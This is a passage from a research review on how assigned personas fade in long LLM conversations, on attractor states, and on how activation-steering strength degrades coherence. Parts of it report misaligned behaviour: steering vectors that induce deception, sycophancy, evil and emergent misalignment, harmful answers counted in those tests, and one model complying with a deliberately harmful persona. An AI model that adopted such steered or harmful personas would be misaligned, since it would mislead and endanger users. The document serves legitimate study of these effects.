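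The default replies also changed over the conversation. For the cold persona, the distance between persona and default shrank by more than the persona's ratings rose. In DeepSeek, for example, the ratings rose by 0.82 points while the distance fell by 1.15. Roughly a third of the convergence across the three models therefore seems to come from the default replies becoming less warm. For sarcasm in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, nearly all the change was in the persona's replies.

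How much a persona faded also depended on the subject of the conversation. The cold persona moved 1.29 points toward the default in mental health and 0.92 in medicine, but only about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Sarcasm faded least in entertainment, where a sarcastic reply probably does the least harm.

The scripts make the comparison fair but artificial, because a scripted user carries on politely however rude the last answer was. The researchers also limited how much of the conversation the model could process at once, so early replies in character may have been cut from its input and stopped reinforcing the persona.

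### What replaces a fictional character

Five ratings can't establish that the default persona has returned, since a bland answer might get the same scores. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) also examined the wording of the answers. The study had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The researchers asked the model the same test questions at ten points in each conversation. The longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the persona prompt never dropped out.

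As the conversation went on, the characters' personality questionnaire scores and language moved closer to those of the same model without a persona. The researchers used software to find word patterns that distinguished each character from the default, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston and "As an AI" for the assistant. The character's patterns became rarer and the assistant's became more common. By the last round, the researchers found 41 percent fewer patterns that separated the two. The change in language is better evidence of reversion than the questionnaire scores, because a character that had only become bland would have no reason to start calling itself an AI.

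Larger models drifted less from their assigned personas, but even the largest drifted. Personas faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself.

Some results improved as the characters faded back toward the default. At first, the characters answered general instructions less well than the default and were more willing to answer harmful questions, but both gaps narrowed over time. In the interview-style conversations, however, the characters also refused more and more harmless requests, which moved them further from the default. After 102 rounds as the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma 3 refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, a request it had answered in character at the start.

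### When the persona drops out of the system prompt

In these experiments, the persona stayed in the system prompt throughout. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied what happens when the persona disappears from the system prompt mid-conversation. The case began with a real failure in February 2026, when "Paul", a personal agent running continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by talking about Paul as someone else.

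The model lost the Paul persona because of a software bug. The software included the persona in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still see the earlier conversation in which it had spoken as Paul, but it no longer had the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the persona was weakened by repetitive exchanges with the software's regular automatic check-ins, known as heartbeats.

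Fraile Navarro recreated both conditions. When the software sent the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the persona only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed, for example by ignoring the user or treating Paul as a third party. A single heartbeat was enough to cause a failure, and fifteen made failure no more likely. Restoring the persona fixed the next reply in all ten sessions where this was tried.

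Conversation could sometimes keep the persona going. None of 20 sessions showed visible signs of losing Paul when the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a rich conversation with a person rather than a heartbeat. But an agent without the persona may not show it. In another test, all ten agents without the persona replied normally to a message that left out Paul's name, then identified themselves as Claude when the user asked, "who am I talking to right now?"

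Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion, because nothing in the ordinary conversation gives it away. The same thing happened after an apparent recovery. When a user corrected a failing agent, it sometimes went back to chatting normally, but only one of 18 such agents still spoke as Paul when asked, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the persona in the system prompt. (Fraile Navarro revised the categories for these answers after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave nearly the same result.)

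However, the agents may have stopped being Paul because they were following their current system prompt, rather than falling back on a trained default. After the persona disappeared, that prompt still contained about 27,000 characters of instructions from the software that ran the agents. The experiment covers one model and one software setup, and it mainly shows that a conversation history can't be relied on to preserve a persona by itself.

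### When and how to remind a model

If a persona fades while its instructions are still in place, the obvious remedy is to repeat them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested when to give such a reminder and what to put in it. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms, which gave a total score between 0 and 54.

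Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Drift is therefore still a problem in 2026 models, even in fairly short conversations.

Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved far enough from its starting point. The timing made no consistent difference, but the content of the reminders mattered more. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22 to 27 percent, and repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35 to 38 percent. The most effective method used a separate model to compare the student's recent behavior with its early behavior and write a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87 percent, though the average score still fell to 18.9.

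That last figure probably overstates how well the method works. The separate model saw the judges' ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so its corrections partly targeted what was being scored. They might do less for parts of the persona that nobody measured.

The software deleted each reminder after one reply, and the reminder's effect also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level over intervals with a reminder and dropped about five points over intervals without one. The model could still play the student when prompted, so it had not lost the ability.

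### Attractor states

When two models talk to each other without a human, their conversations often settle into a recurring pattern, called an attractor state. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic named this pattern "spiritual bliss".

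Other models have their own patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from a research programme supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, reports 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures, whatever the subject. When asked to talk about climbing, the two copies offered each other tailored training plans and ended up repeating "Grades are local." A system prompt that banned frameworks and decision trees worked at first, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure.

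Ko and Geiping looked for such patterns more systematically, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into an embedding and tracked how the embeddings changed over each debate. Debates between copies of one model started in roughly the same region as the other debates, then moved toward a region typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

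It is less certain how distinct these areas are. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, and divide it by the spread of the model's own replies. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score can never be below 1, and two identical clusters would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The finding that repeated debates ended in similar places is more convincing.

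The researchers also paired different models to find out which would influence the other more. Let a and b be the places where two models end up when each talks to its own copy, and m the place where the first ends up when it talks to the second. The pull on the first model is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

With a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and m = (1, 3), for example, α = 4/16 = 0.25. The first model has moved a quarter of the way toward its partner and 3 units sideways. On average, α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so Haiku was much harder to pull away from its usual pattern. Its partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. But the sideways movement was large for every model, so the pairs didn't just settle on a mix of their two usual patterns.

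An attractor state could be the model's default persona appearing when no user gives it a task. That would explain why the patterns differ between models and why GPT-5.2 keeps offering plans. But Claude does not answer ordinary questions with strings of symbols, and if the attractor were simply the default persona, the conversations should start there instead of taking many turns to reach it.

More plausibly, the attractor exaggerates parts of the default persona. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude leans slightly toward talk of consciousness and bliss, and that this leaning is too weak to notice in a normal answer but grows when the model keeps building on its own output. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post, attributes the state more to the conversation, because the two sides drift toward claims that neither can contradict, such as "everything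 is one". Both accounts depend on feedback between the models. If so, an attractor state differs from the ordinary assistant that returned in the 100-turn conversations.

Attractors can still displace an assigned persona. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of tests where it had a specific task or role.

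### Why personas revert

Attention decay explains why a persona would weaken as a conversation grows and why reminders help. It doesn't explain what replaces the persona, and it doesn't easily explain why some personas last longer than others. Falling attention should weaken any instruction, yet Gemini stayed sarcastic for 100 turns while its cold persona became warmer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that task-focused conversations eroded a character faster, even after they adjusted for length.

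A persona can also change without its instructions being diluted. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the default persona in 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, with AI coding agents. They copied each session at several points and asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a new conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might choose Python. Meaningless filler of the same length did not have this effect, so length alone can't be the cause. The change was already present at the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. Its size is uncertain, because LLM judges from five model families disagreed even on the direction of the average effect. They largely agreed, however, on which models changed most.

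Another explanation is that training rewards agreeable answers. This fits the 100-turn study well, since users tend to dislike sarcasm and coldness. Leins and colleagues suggest that such training might also weaken personas such as the student with ADHD. Reani and colleagues found a further hint in a separate test with a deliberately harmful persona. GPT-4o mini refused to play it in all 100 trials and DeepSeek's service blocked all 100, but Gemini, the model that had stayed sarcastic, complied every time. With only three models, that could be a coincidence. Agreeableness also can't explain why LLaMA2 stopped following instructions about language or format, since answering in French is no less agreeable than answering in English.

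The third explanation is a pull toward the default persona, and it is the only one of the three that predicts where a fading persona will end up. The word patterns in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study support it most directly. But models don't always move toward the default. LLaMA2 adopted its partner's instruction, coding sessions shifted the default itself, and the default can also drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Some of the apparent pull may come from the conversation, because a user who keeps asking for recipes and financial advice is making the kind of requests an assistant normally answers.

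These explanations can all hold at once, because as the persona's instructions lose influence, the model relies more on its training and on the recent conversation, both of which favoured an ordinary assistant in most of these experiments. Testing a persona much warmer than the default would help separate the explanations. If training toward agreeable answers is the main cause, a gushing persona should last longer than a cold one. If the model tends to return to its default from either direction, the gushing persona should cool down about as fast as the cold one warms up.

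## Activation steering at increasing strength

With activation steering, researchers can keep the prompt fixed, raise the steering coefficient in steps, and record how the persona and the text change.

### Trait scores peak, but coherence only falls

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested activation steering at increasing strength on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The behaviors fell into five groups: familiar character types such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviors such as deception, formatting habits such as writing in capitals, and public figures such as Marie Curie.

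For each behavior, the researchers used contrasting prompts and 20 questions to compute the difference in mean activations at layer 15. They then added the resulting vector at that layer with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

The trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. However, a few behaviors, mostly formatting habits, kept improving with stronger steering.

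The trait score probably falls because a model that can no longer form sentences can't express a trait, whether by telling a joke or defending veganism. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar curve for individual tokens in a simplified model. As steering gets stronger, most tokens become more likely, reach a peak and then become less likely, until a few tokens take up nearly all the probability. One sample in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) looks much like that end state. At a coefficient of 2.5, the answer consisted mostly of the words "just", "it" and "right". Coherence had dropped by 90 points and the trait score by almost 10.

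Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to ordinary persona prompts. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages probably make steering look worse than it has to be, because they may include the highest coefficients, which nobody would choose in practice, and the prompts had no equivalent of a coefficient of 20. The curves are more informative because they show that even modest steering reduces coherence somewhat.

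### Personality traits and public figures

Steering worked much better for some kinds of behavior than for others. This table gives the average trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B when steered and when only prompted.

| Behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types (pirate, vegan and so on) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

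Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't give it knowledge. Neuroticism affects how a model talks about any topic, whereas playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work. Single behaviors mostly fit this pattern. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower on the Marie Curie and doctor personas.

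The model plays Marie Curie well when prompted, so it has facts about her. The problem may be how researchers make the vector. A prompt with her name in it stays in the model's input, so the model can use different facts for different questions. A steering vector is a single average over 20 questions, so details about radium or Warsaw will mostly have cancelled out, leaving what all the answers shared, such as an old-fashioned, scientific manner.

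This explanation doesn't account for the mixed results on formatting habits, which need no biographical knowledge. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak also steered only at layer 15, and some behaviors might respond better at another layer.

The personality result is less certain than the result for public figures, which came last in both analyses. In the experiment with rising coefficients, personality traits had lower peaks than the familiar types and faded sooner. This seems to conflict with their much higher average in the table, and Bas and Novak don't explain why. They also warn that their judge may give exaggerated responses higher scores, so a score of 90.8 for a personality trait could reflect a caricature.

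The number of examples used to build a vector also mattered. The vegan persona peaked at a low coefficient when the vector came from few examples, but with more examples it kept getting stronger as the coefficient rose, and the text broke down at a higher coefficient. Bas and Novak attribute this to noise, because a vector averaged over more examples contains less that is unrelated to veganism.

### Amplifying and suppressing a trait

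Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering damaged coherence whether they amplified a trait or suppressed it, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients and more steeply when they amplified it. This held in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for all six personas: evil, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist.

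They suggest that the difference arises because suppressing humour moves the model toward the plain answers it writes all the time, while amplifying humour moves it toward text unlike anything it normally writes.

Their sample answers from Qwen2.5-7B show the decline. The humorous persona explains how to recycle household items, and the defeatist one advises someone who missed a deadline. In both cases the system prompt already includes an instruction to adopt the persona, so the first row shows the effect of the prompt alone.

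| Coefficient | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

Each score comes from a single answer, so small differences mean little, but the two personas responded very differently to steering. The humour prompt alone had already made the model very funny, and a coefficient of 1 added only about 3 points of humour while lowering coherence by 33. The defeatist prompt had only half worked, and the same coefficient added 35 points to the trait while lowering coherence by 19. Steering seems to be more useful when the prompt leaves room to strengthen the trait.

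The passionate persona stayed coherent at higher strengths than either. At a coefficient of 1, its appeal to save a local bookshop scored 97.5 for passion and 91.9 for coherence. Izawa and colleagues noticed that incoherent answers from the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, as if the emotional intensity had kept rising after the answers stopped making sense.

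### Damage that exams miss

In the experiments by Izawa and colleagues, steering barely changed scores on the MMLU exam for any persona except hallucination. Scores for the other five personas changed by at most 0.5 percent, even at coefficients where the text was already incoherent.

The test format probably explains much of this. An MMLU answer is one letter, so the vector, which acts only on the answer's tokens, has very little to change. An explanation of recycling runs to hundreds of tokens, and each strange token becomes part of the input for the next. The stable scores are therefore good evidence that the model's knowledge survives steering, but not that the model is still usable.

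The other standard measures did only slightly better. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, although coherence fell much more in one. Perplexity followed coherence more closely in Llama and in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose as coherence fell at high coefficients of a uniform push. Perplexity may therefore be a useful warning in some models, but it isn't dependable.

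IFEval scores fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. Part of that delay may come from how the model chose tokens. For MMLU and IFEval, it always took the most probable next token, while for the coherence test it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Drawing at random gives a damaged model more chances to pick a bad token and build on it.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors up and down in each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, within a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested that coefficient, unchanged, on new questions.

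With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable coefficient except zero, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the second test. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the limit, and acknowledges that an undamaged model could fail the 1-point limit by chance alone. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict the steady MMLU scores in the other study.

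More worryingly, settings that met the 3-point limit still lowered scores by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, which Raj had not used to choose the coefficients. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. But if steering mainly disturbs extended writing, we would expect a larger loss on GSM8K.

Steering had two more problems in free-form answers. Raj had a model write sets of three answers, with a trait suppressed, unsteered and amplified, and a judge rated the trait from 0 to 4. Average sycophancy changed as intended, from 1.35 when suppressed to 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when amplified. But average hallucination rose from 1.86 unsteered to about 2.08 whether the trait was suppressed or amplified, even though the same settings had worked on two-option questions. Raj also had to exclude 12 of the 288 sets,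 all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

### Steering away from hallucination

Developers may want to subtract a trait that a model picked up in training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on flawed data, such as mathematics problems with wrong solutions, and found that the models also became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Subtracting the matching persona vector while the trained model was answering reversed these changes, but could lower MMLU scores.

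The researchers then tried preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose that fitting the flawed data requires the activations to move three units toward hallucination. Training would ordinarily change the weights to produce that shift, but it doesn't need to if the steering vector already supplies it. When training ends, the researchers remove the vector, and most of the hallucination disappears. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and reports little or no loss on MMLU.

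*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether the two methods also remove things worth keeping. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, each worded as 20 different question-and-answer conversations. This training raised its accuracy on questions about the new facts from about 6 percent to 93 percent, but the model also hallucinated more. A true fact the model has never seen looks much like an invented one, so learning to state the new facts may also have taught it to state things it was unsure of.

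Both kinds of steering could return hallucination to its original level. Steering the finished model required a coefficient of 2.0 and reduced accuracy on the new facts from 93 to 37 percent. Preventative steering required a coefficient of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79 percent. Steering the finished model also lowered MMLU scores substantially, but preventative steering did not.

The model still retained the facts when its score dropped to 37 percent, since setting the coefficient back to zero would restore the 93 percent. The vector may have made the model less likely to state anything uncertain, including what it had just learned. If so, many of the lost answers would be "I don't know" rather than errors. The reported scores don't separate the two, and the difference matters to users because a wrong date is much more harmful than "I don't know". The steering also covered every layer, which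 is a heavier intervention than the single-layer steering of Izawa and colleagues and may be why MMLU scores fell more.

When the researchers applied preventative steering while training a model on correct medical answers, which had not made the model worse on their own, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed. The drop may be welcome for these two traits, but it means that the method can alter the default persona as well as protect it.

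### When a low coherence score means success

The coherence score is also flawed for hallucination, because the grading prompt that Izawa and colleagues used includes a "no hallucinations" standard that a persona meant to invent facts can't meet. As the hallucination vector gets stronger, the score may therefore fall because the persona is working, even if every sentence is clear. Bas and Novak's relevance score has the same flaw, since it penalizes hallucinations, one of the behaviors they were trying to produce.

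Other personas may lose points for their style. The defeatist answer at a coefficient of 2.0 scored only 52.8 for coherence. It is full of "you know" and "uh", but its advice is still understandable, and a resigned person might well talk like that. The recycling answer before any steering was a readable list of tips with too many jokes, and it scored only 78.3.

A narrower definition of coherence helps. *ORBIT* (2026), which tests a method for steering several traits at once, has its judge, GPT-4o mini, consider grammar, consistency within the answer and whether the answer responds to the question, but not factual correctness. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, its coherence scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the original judge's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so the scores are unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. This doesn't prove that the definition is right,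 because two judges can share the same mistaken standard.

The choice of definition matters most for mild declines. A drop in score from 90 to 75 could reflect damaged text, a successful hallucination persona or a character who mumbles. The humorous answer that scored 0.3 would count as a breakdown under any reasonable definition.

### A larger, newer model

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar series on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 27 billion. The steering vector represents the change in the model's activations after training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers added the vector at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers and gave the model 313 requests that a safe assistant should refuse. They counted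 an answer as coherent if it scored above 50.

At a steering coefficient of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, with an average score of 94. At 3, only 63 were coherent and the average score was 26. At 5, 4 were coherent and the average score was 4. Some of the incoherent answers contained only repeated formatting markers.

The number of answers that were both coherent and harmful followed the upside-down U that Bas and Novak had found, with one at a coefficient of 1, more at intermediate strengths, and none at 5. The count fell to zero because the model could barely write coherent text, not because strong steering had made it safe again. Clear refusals would have earned high coherence scores, and almost no answers did. When any trait score falls at high strength, the fall may likewise have nothing to do with the trait.

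A larger model can still collapse. The steering coefficients don't show whether Qwen3.5-27B, which was degrading at 3, is more or less robust than Qwen2.5-7B, whose humorous answer had failed by 1.5.

### Why coefficients don't compare

A coefficient scales a steering vector without correcting for its length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that these lengths differ widely between datasets, even when the individual pairs of examples differ by similar amounts. This happens because the vector is an average of the differences between paired answers, and differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. If both differences were (3, 4), the average would have length 5. A trait that looks different from one question to the next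 therefore tends to get a shorter vector, so the same coefficient gives it a weaker push.

The effect of a push also depends on the size of the activations it changes. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activations grow exponentially from the early layers to the late ones in every model it tested, and that the pattern of growth differed even between models of the same family. They also tend to be larger in bigger models, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out. A better measure of strength is the length of the push as a share of the length of a typical activation:

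relative strength = |α| × length of v / typical length of h

With a coefficient of 1, a steering vector of length 3.7 gives a push equal to 10 percent of the activation's length at a layer where activations typically have length 37. At a later layer where they typically have length 370, the same push is 1 percent. Raj reports this ratio alongside the coefficients. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales every push to the length of the token's activation, so a coefficient of 0.5 always gives a push half that length.

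The number of layers also matters, because each layer passes its altered activations on to the next. The series on Qwen3.5-27B added a vector at 16 layers, while Bas and Novak added theirs at one. In another test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues used a vector from training on secure code, added it at four later layers, and kept the coefficient at 3. All 313 answers were coherent, compared with 63 in the main series. They used a coefficient of 9 at the same four layers with another vector, taken from a more lightly trained copy of the model. That copy had probably changed less and so produced a shorter vector.

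Relative strength corrects for a vector's length, but not for its direction or the depth of the layer where it is applied. Raj found that random vectors of the same length as the learned ones had almost no effect on the target behavior. The best layers were about 35 to 52 percent of the way through three of Raj's models, but 63 to 70 percent of the way through Qwen2.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a theory in which the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, even with the same model, layer and vector.

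A more practical solution is to compare results at equal quality and ignore the coefficients. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this with a search. It starts with coefficients from 0 to 10 and tests the middle value, 5. If the answers are more coherent than the target, the search moves to the upper half and tests 7.5. If they are less coherent, it tests 2.5. It keeps halving the range until it has closed in on the target, then estimates the trait score at that level of coherence. The method with the higher trait score gives more of the persona for the same loss of quality. (Izawa and colleagues use a related comparison to test a remedy that steers only a few small components of one layer.)

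The search works only if coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises, which is what Bas and Novak observed. Any flaw in the coherence score also affects the search. If the judge penalizes invented facts, a hallucination persona would reach the target at too low a coefficient and appear harder to steer than it is.

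## Why strong activation steering produces incoherent text

A very strong persona can still be coherent. In one sample from Izawa and colleagues, a prompt alone produced an appeal to save a bookshop that scored 93.0 for passion and 94.4 for coherence. So when activation steering turns an answer into repetitions of "like", the cause may be the steering method rather than a limit on how strong the persona can be.

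If extreme personas are incoherent by nature, every way of producing them should damage the text about equally. But if activation steering causes the incoherence, a better way of applying it should reach the same trait score with less damage.

### The out-of-range hypothesis

During training, a model's later layers receive only activations that its earlier layers computed from text. These occupy a small part of the space of possible activations. The main explanation for the incoherent text is that strong steering moves activations outside that part, where training never determined what the later layers should do.

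Researchers often call the normal region a manifold, meaning a thin and possibly curved surface inside a larger space. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the idea into a formula. They assume that steered activations have a "validity" between 0 and 1, which measures how well the later layers can still process them and falls with distance from the manifold:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

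Here m is the steering coefficient, m₀ is its value where the steered activations lie closest to the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. The model's tendency toward the trait is (am + c) × D(m) plus a constant, and its ability to give a usable answer is k × D(m) plus another constant. Steering directly strengthens the trait, but the loss of validity weakens both the trait and the ability to give a usable answer.

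With invented values (m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 2, c = 0, k = 5 and no added constants), the formulas give:

| Coefficient m | Validity D | Trait tendency | Ability to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The trait rises and falls while the ability to answer only falls, as in Bas and Novak's degradation curves.

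Xu and colleagues tested their formulas on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model pairs of prewritten answers, one with the trait and one with its opposite. The ratio of the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers measured its tendency toward the trait, and the sum of those probabilities measured its ability to answer. In most settings the formulas explained more than 95 percent of the variation, including when the researchers scaled up LoRA add-ons or direct weight changes instead of a steering vector.

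That fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the formulas have several adjustable constants, with separate values for positive and negative steering, and could fit many smooth declines. Xu and colleagues used the shape of the decline to infer the distance from the manifold and didn't measure it. Their measure of ability also considers only the two prewritten answers, so a good answer in different words would look like a failure.

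*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any real prompt produces. This holds for difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Even a vector designed to match a real prompt's activation at one token fails to match at the next. But the result applies equally to very weak steering, which does no visible harm, so being outside the set of real activations can't by itself explain why strong steering produces incoherent text. If leaving that set does cause the incoherence, the effect must depend on how far outside the activations are.

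### Moving activations back into range

A more direct test is to return steered activations to the normal range and see whether the text improves. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from a Llama model with 8 billion weights as it processed web pages. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to remove random noise from examples until they resemble the training data. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mixed it in equal parts with noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps.

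The correction was tested on persona vectors for three traits, including evil. At equal fluency, corrected answers had higher trait scores than uncorrected ones. Weaker steering alone can't explain this, because the comparison included uncorrected answers at lower steering strengths. In a separate test with a smaller Llama model, diffusion models trained with more compute corrected the activations better. This also supports the hypothesis, because learning the normal range of activations more accurately should make the correction more useful.

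The correction only reduced the damage, though. In one comparison, the uncorrected evil persona at a coefficient of 2 and the corrected one at 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The corrected answer about punishing criminals was more menacing, but it became ungrammatical halfway through. One reason may be that the diffusion model processes each token separately, so it can't detect when individually normal activations don't belong together.

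If the normal range is curved, a long enough push in a straight line will leave it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows this with the days of the week. The seven days are arranged like points around a clock face, so a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no days. Steering along such a line made the model's prediction jump between days that aren't neighbours, while steering along the curve moved it through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that straight-line steering led to predictions that didn't match the intended distribution of numbers, and that following the curve kept them closer to it.

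Days and numbers have a natural order that humour and defeatism lack, so these results may not carry over to personas. But *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) tested a wider range of concepts. Its method replaces the single push with a series of small learned steps, each depending on where the previous one ended. The resulting paths were curved and differed from token to token. In two Gemma models, this was the first learned steering method to consistently beat prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward a given concept. Fixed vectors therefore seem to cause at least some of the damage.

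### Repetition and truncation

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* sorts the failures of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into repetition collapse, in which the model gets stuck repeating itself, and truncation collapse, in which its answer ends too early. Collapse began abruptly across seven behaviors relevant to AI safety, and the risk depended on the behavior and on whether the researchers amplified or suppressed it.

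Both types could come from the end state that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, in which a few tokens have nearly all the probability. The model will repeat those tokens if they are ordinary words, and will stop early if one of them is the marker that ends an answer.

Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the effect on behavior. Once the opening sentences have the right tone, the model can probably continue in it without further steering, much as it does after a prompt. Steering every later token would then add little to the persona and make the text less coherent. The persona might still fade in a long conversation, as prompted personas often do.

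### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from where researchers add the vector. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and most steering studies add their vector to this total. The total contains everything the model has computed so far, including facts, dates and places, so a vector measured there will include some differences unrelated to the persona. A large coefficient amplifies those differences too.

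The researchers therefore looked for the place where the persona first appears. They computed a difference-in-means vector before and after every attention part and MLP, then compared the vectors' directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the persona vector in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention part of layer 20, then stayed the same to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at layer 14. When the researchers steered the output of each part separately, these attention parts had by far the largest effect on trait scores. (Hallucination in Qwen was an exception and responded best at layer 19.)

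An attention part consists of many heads, small units that work in parallel and whose contributions add up to its output. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers scored each one:

score of head i = (head i's contribution to the persona vector) · (the whole attention part's persona vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the whole vector is (4, 2) and three heads contribute (3, 1), (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0), their scores are 14, 8 and −2. The first head supplies most of the persona vector, and the last one subtracts slightly from it.

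In each model, three heads scored much higher than the rest, and they were the same three for every persona except hallucination in Qwen. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. When they gave Qwen a persona prompt and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, trait scores fell sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Disabling random heads had no such effect. Prompted personas therefore seem to depend on these heads too.

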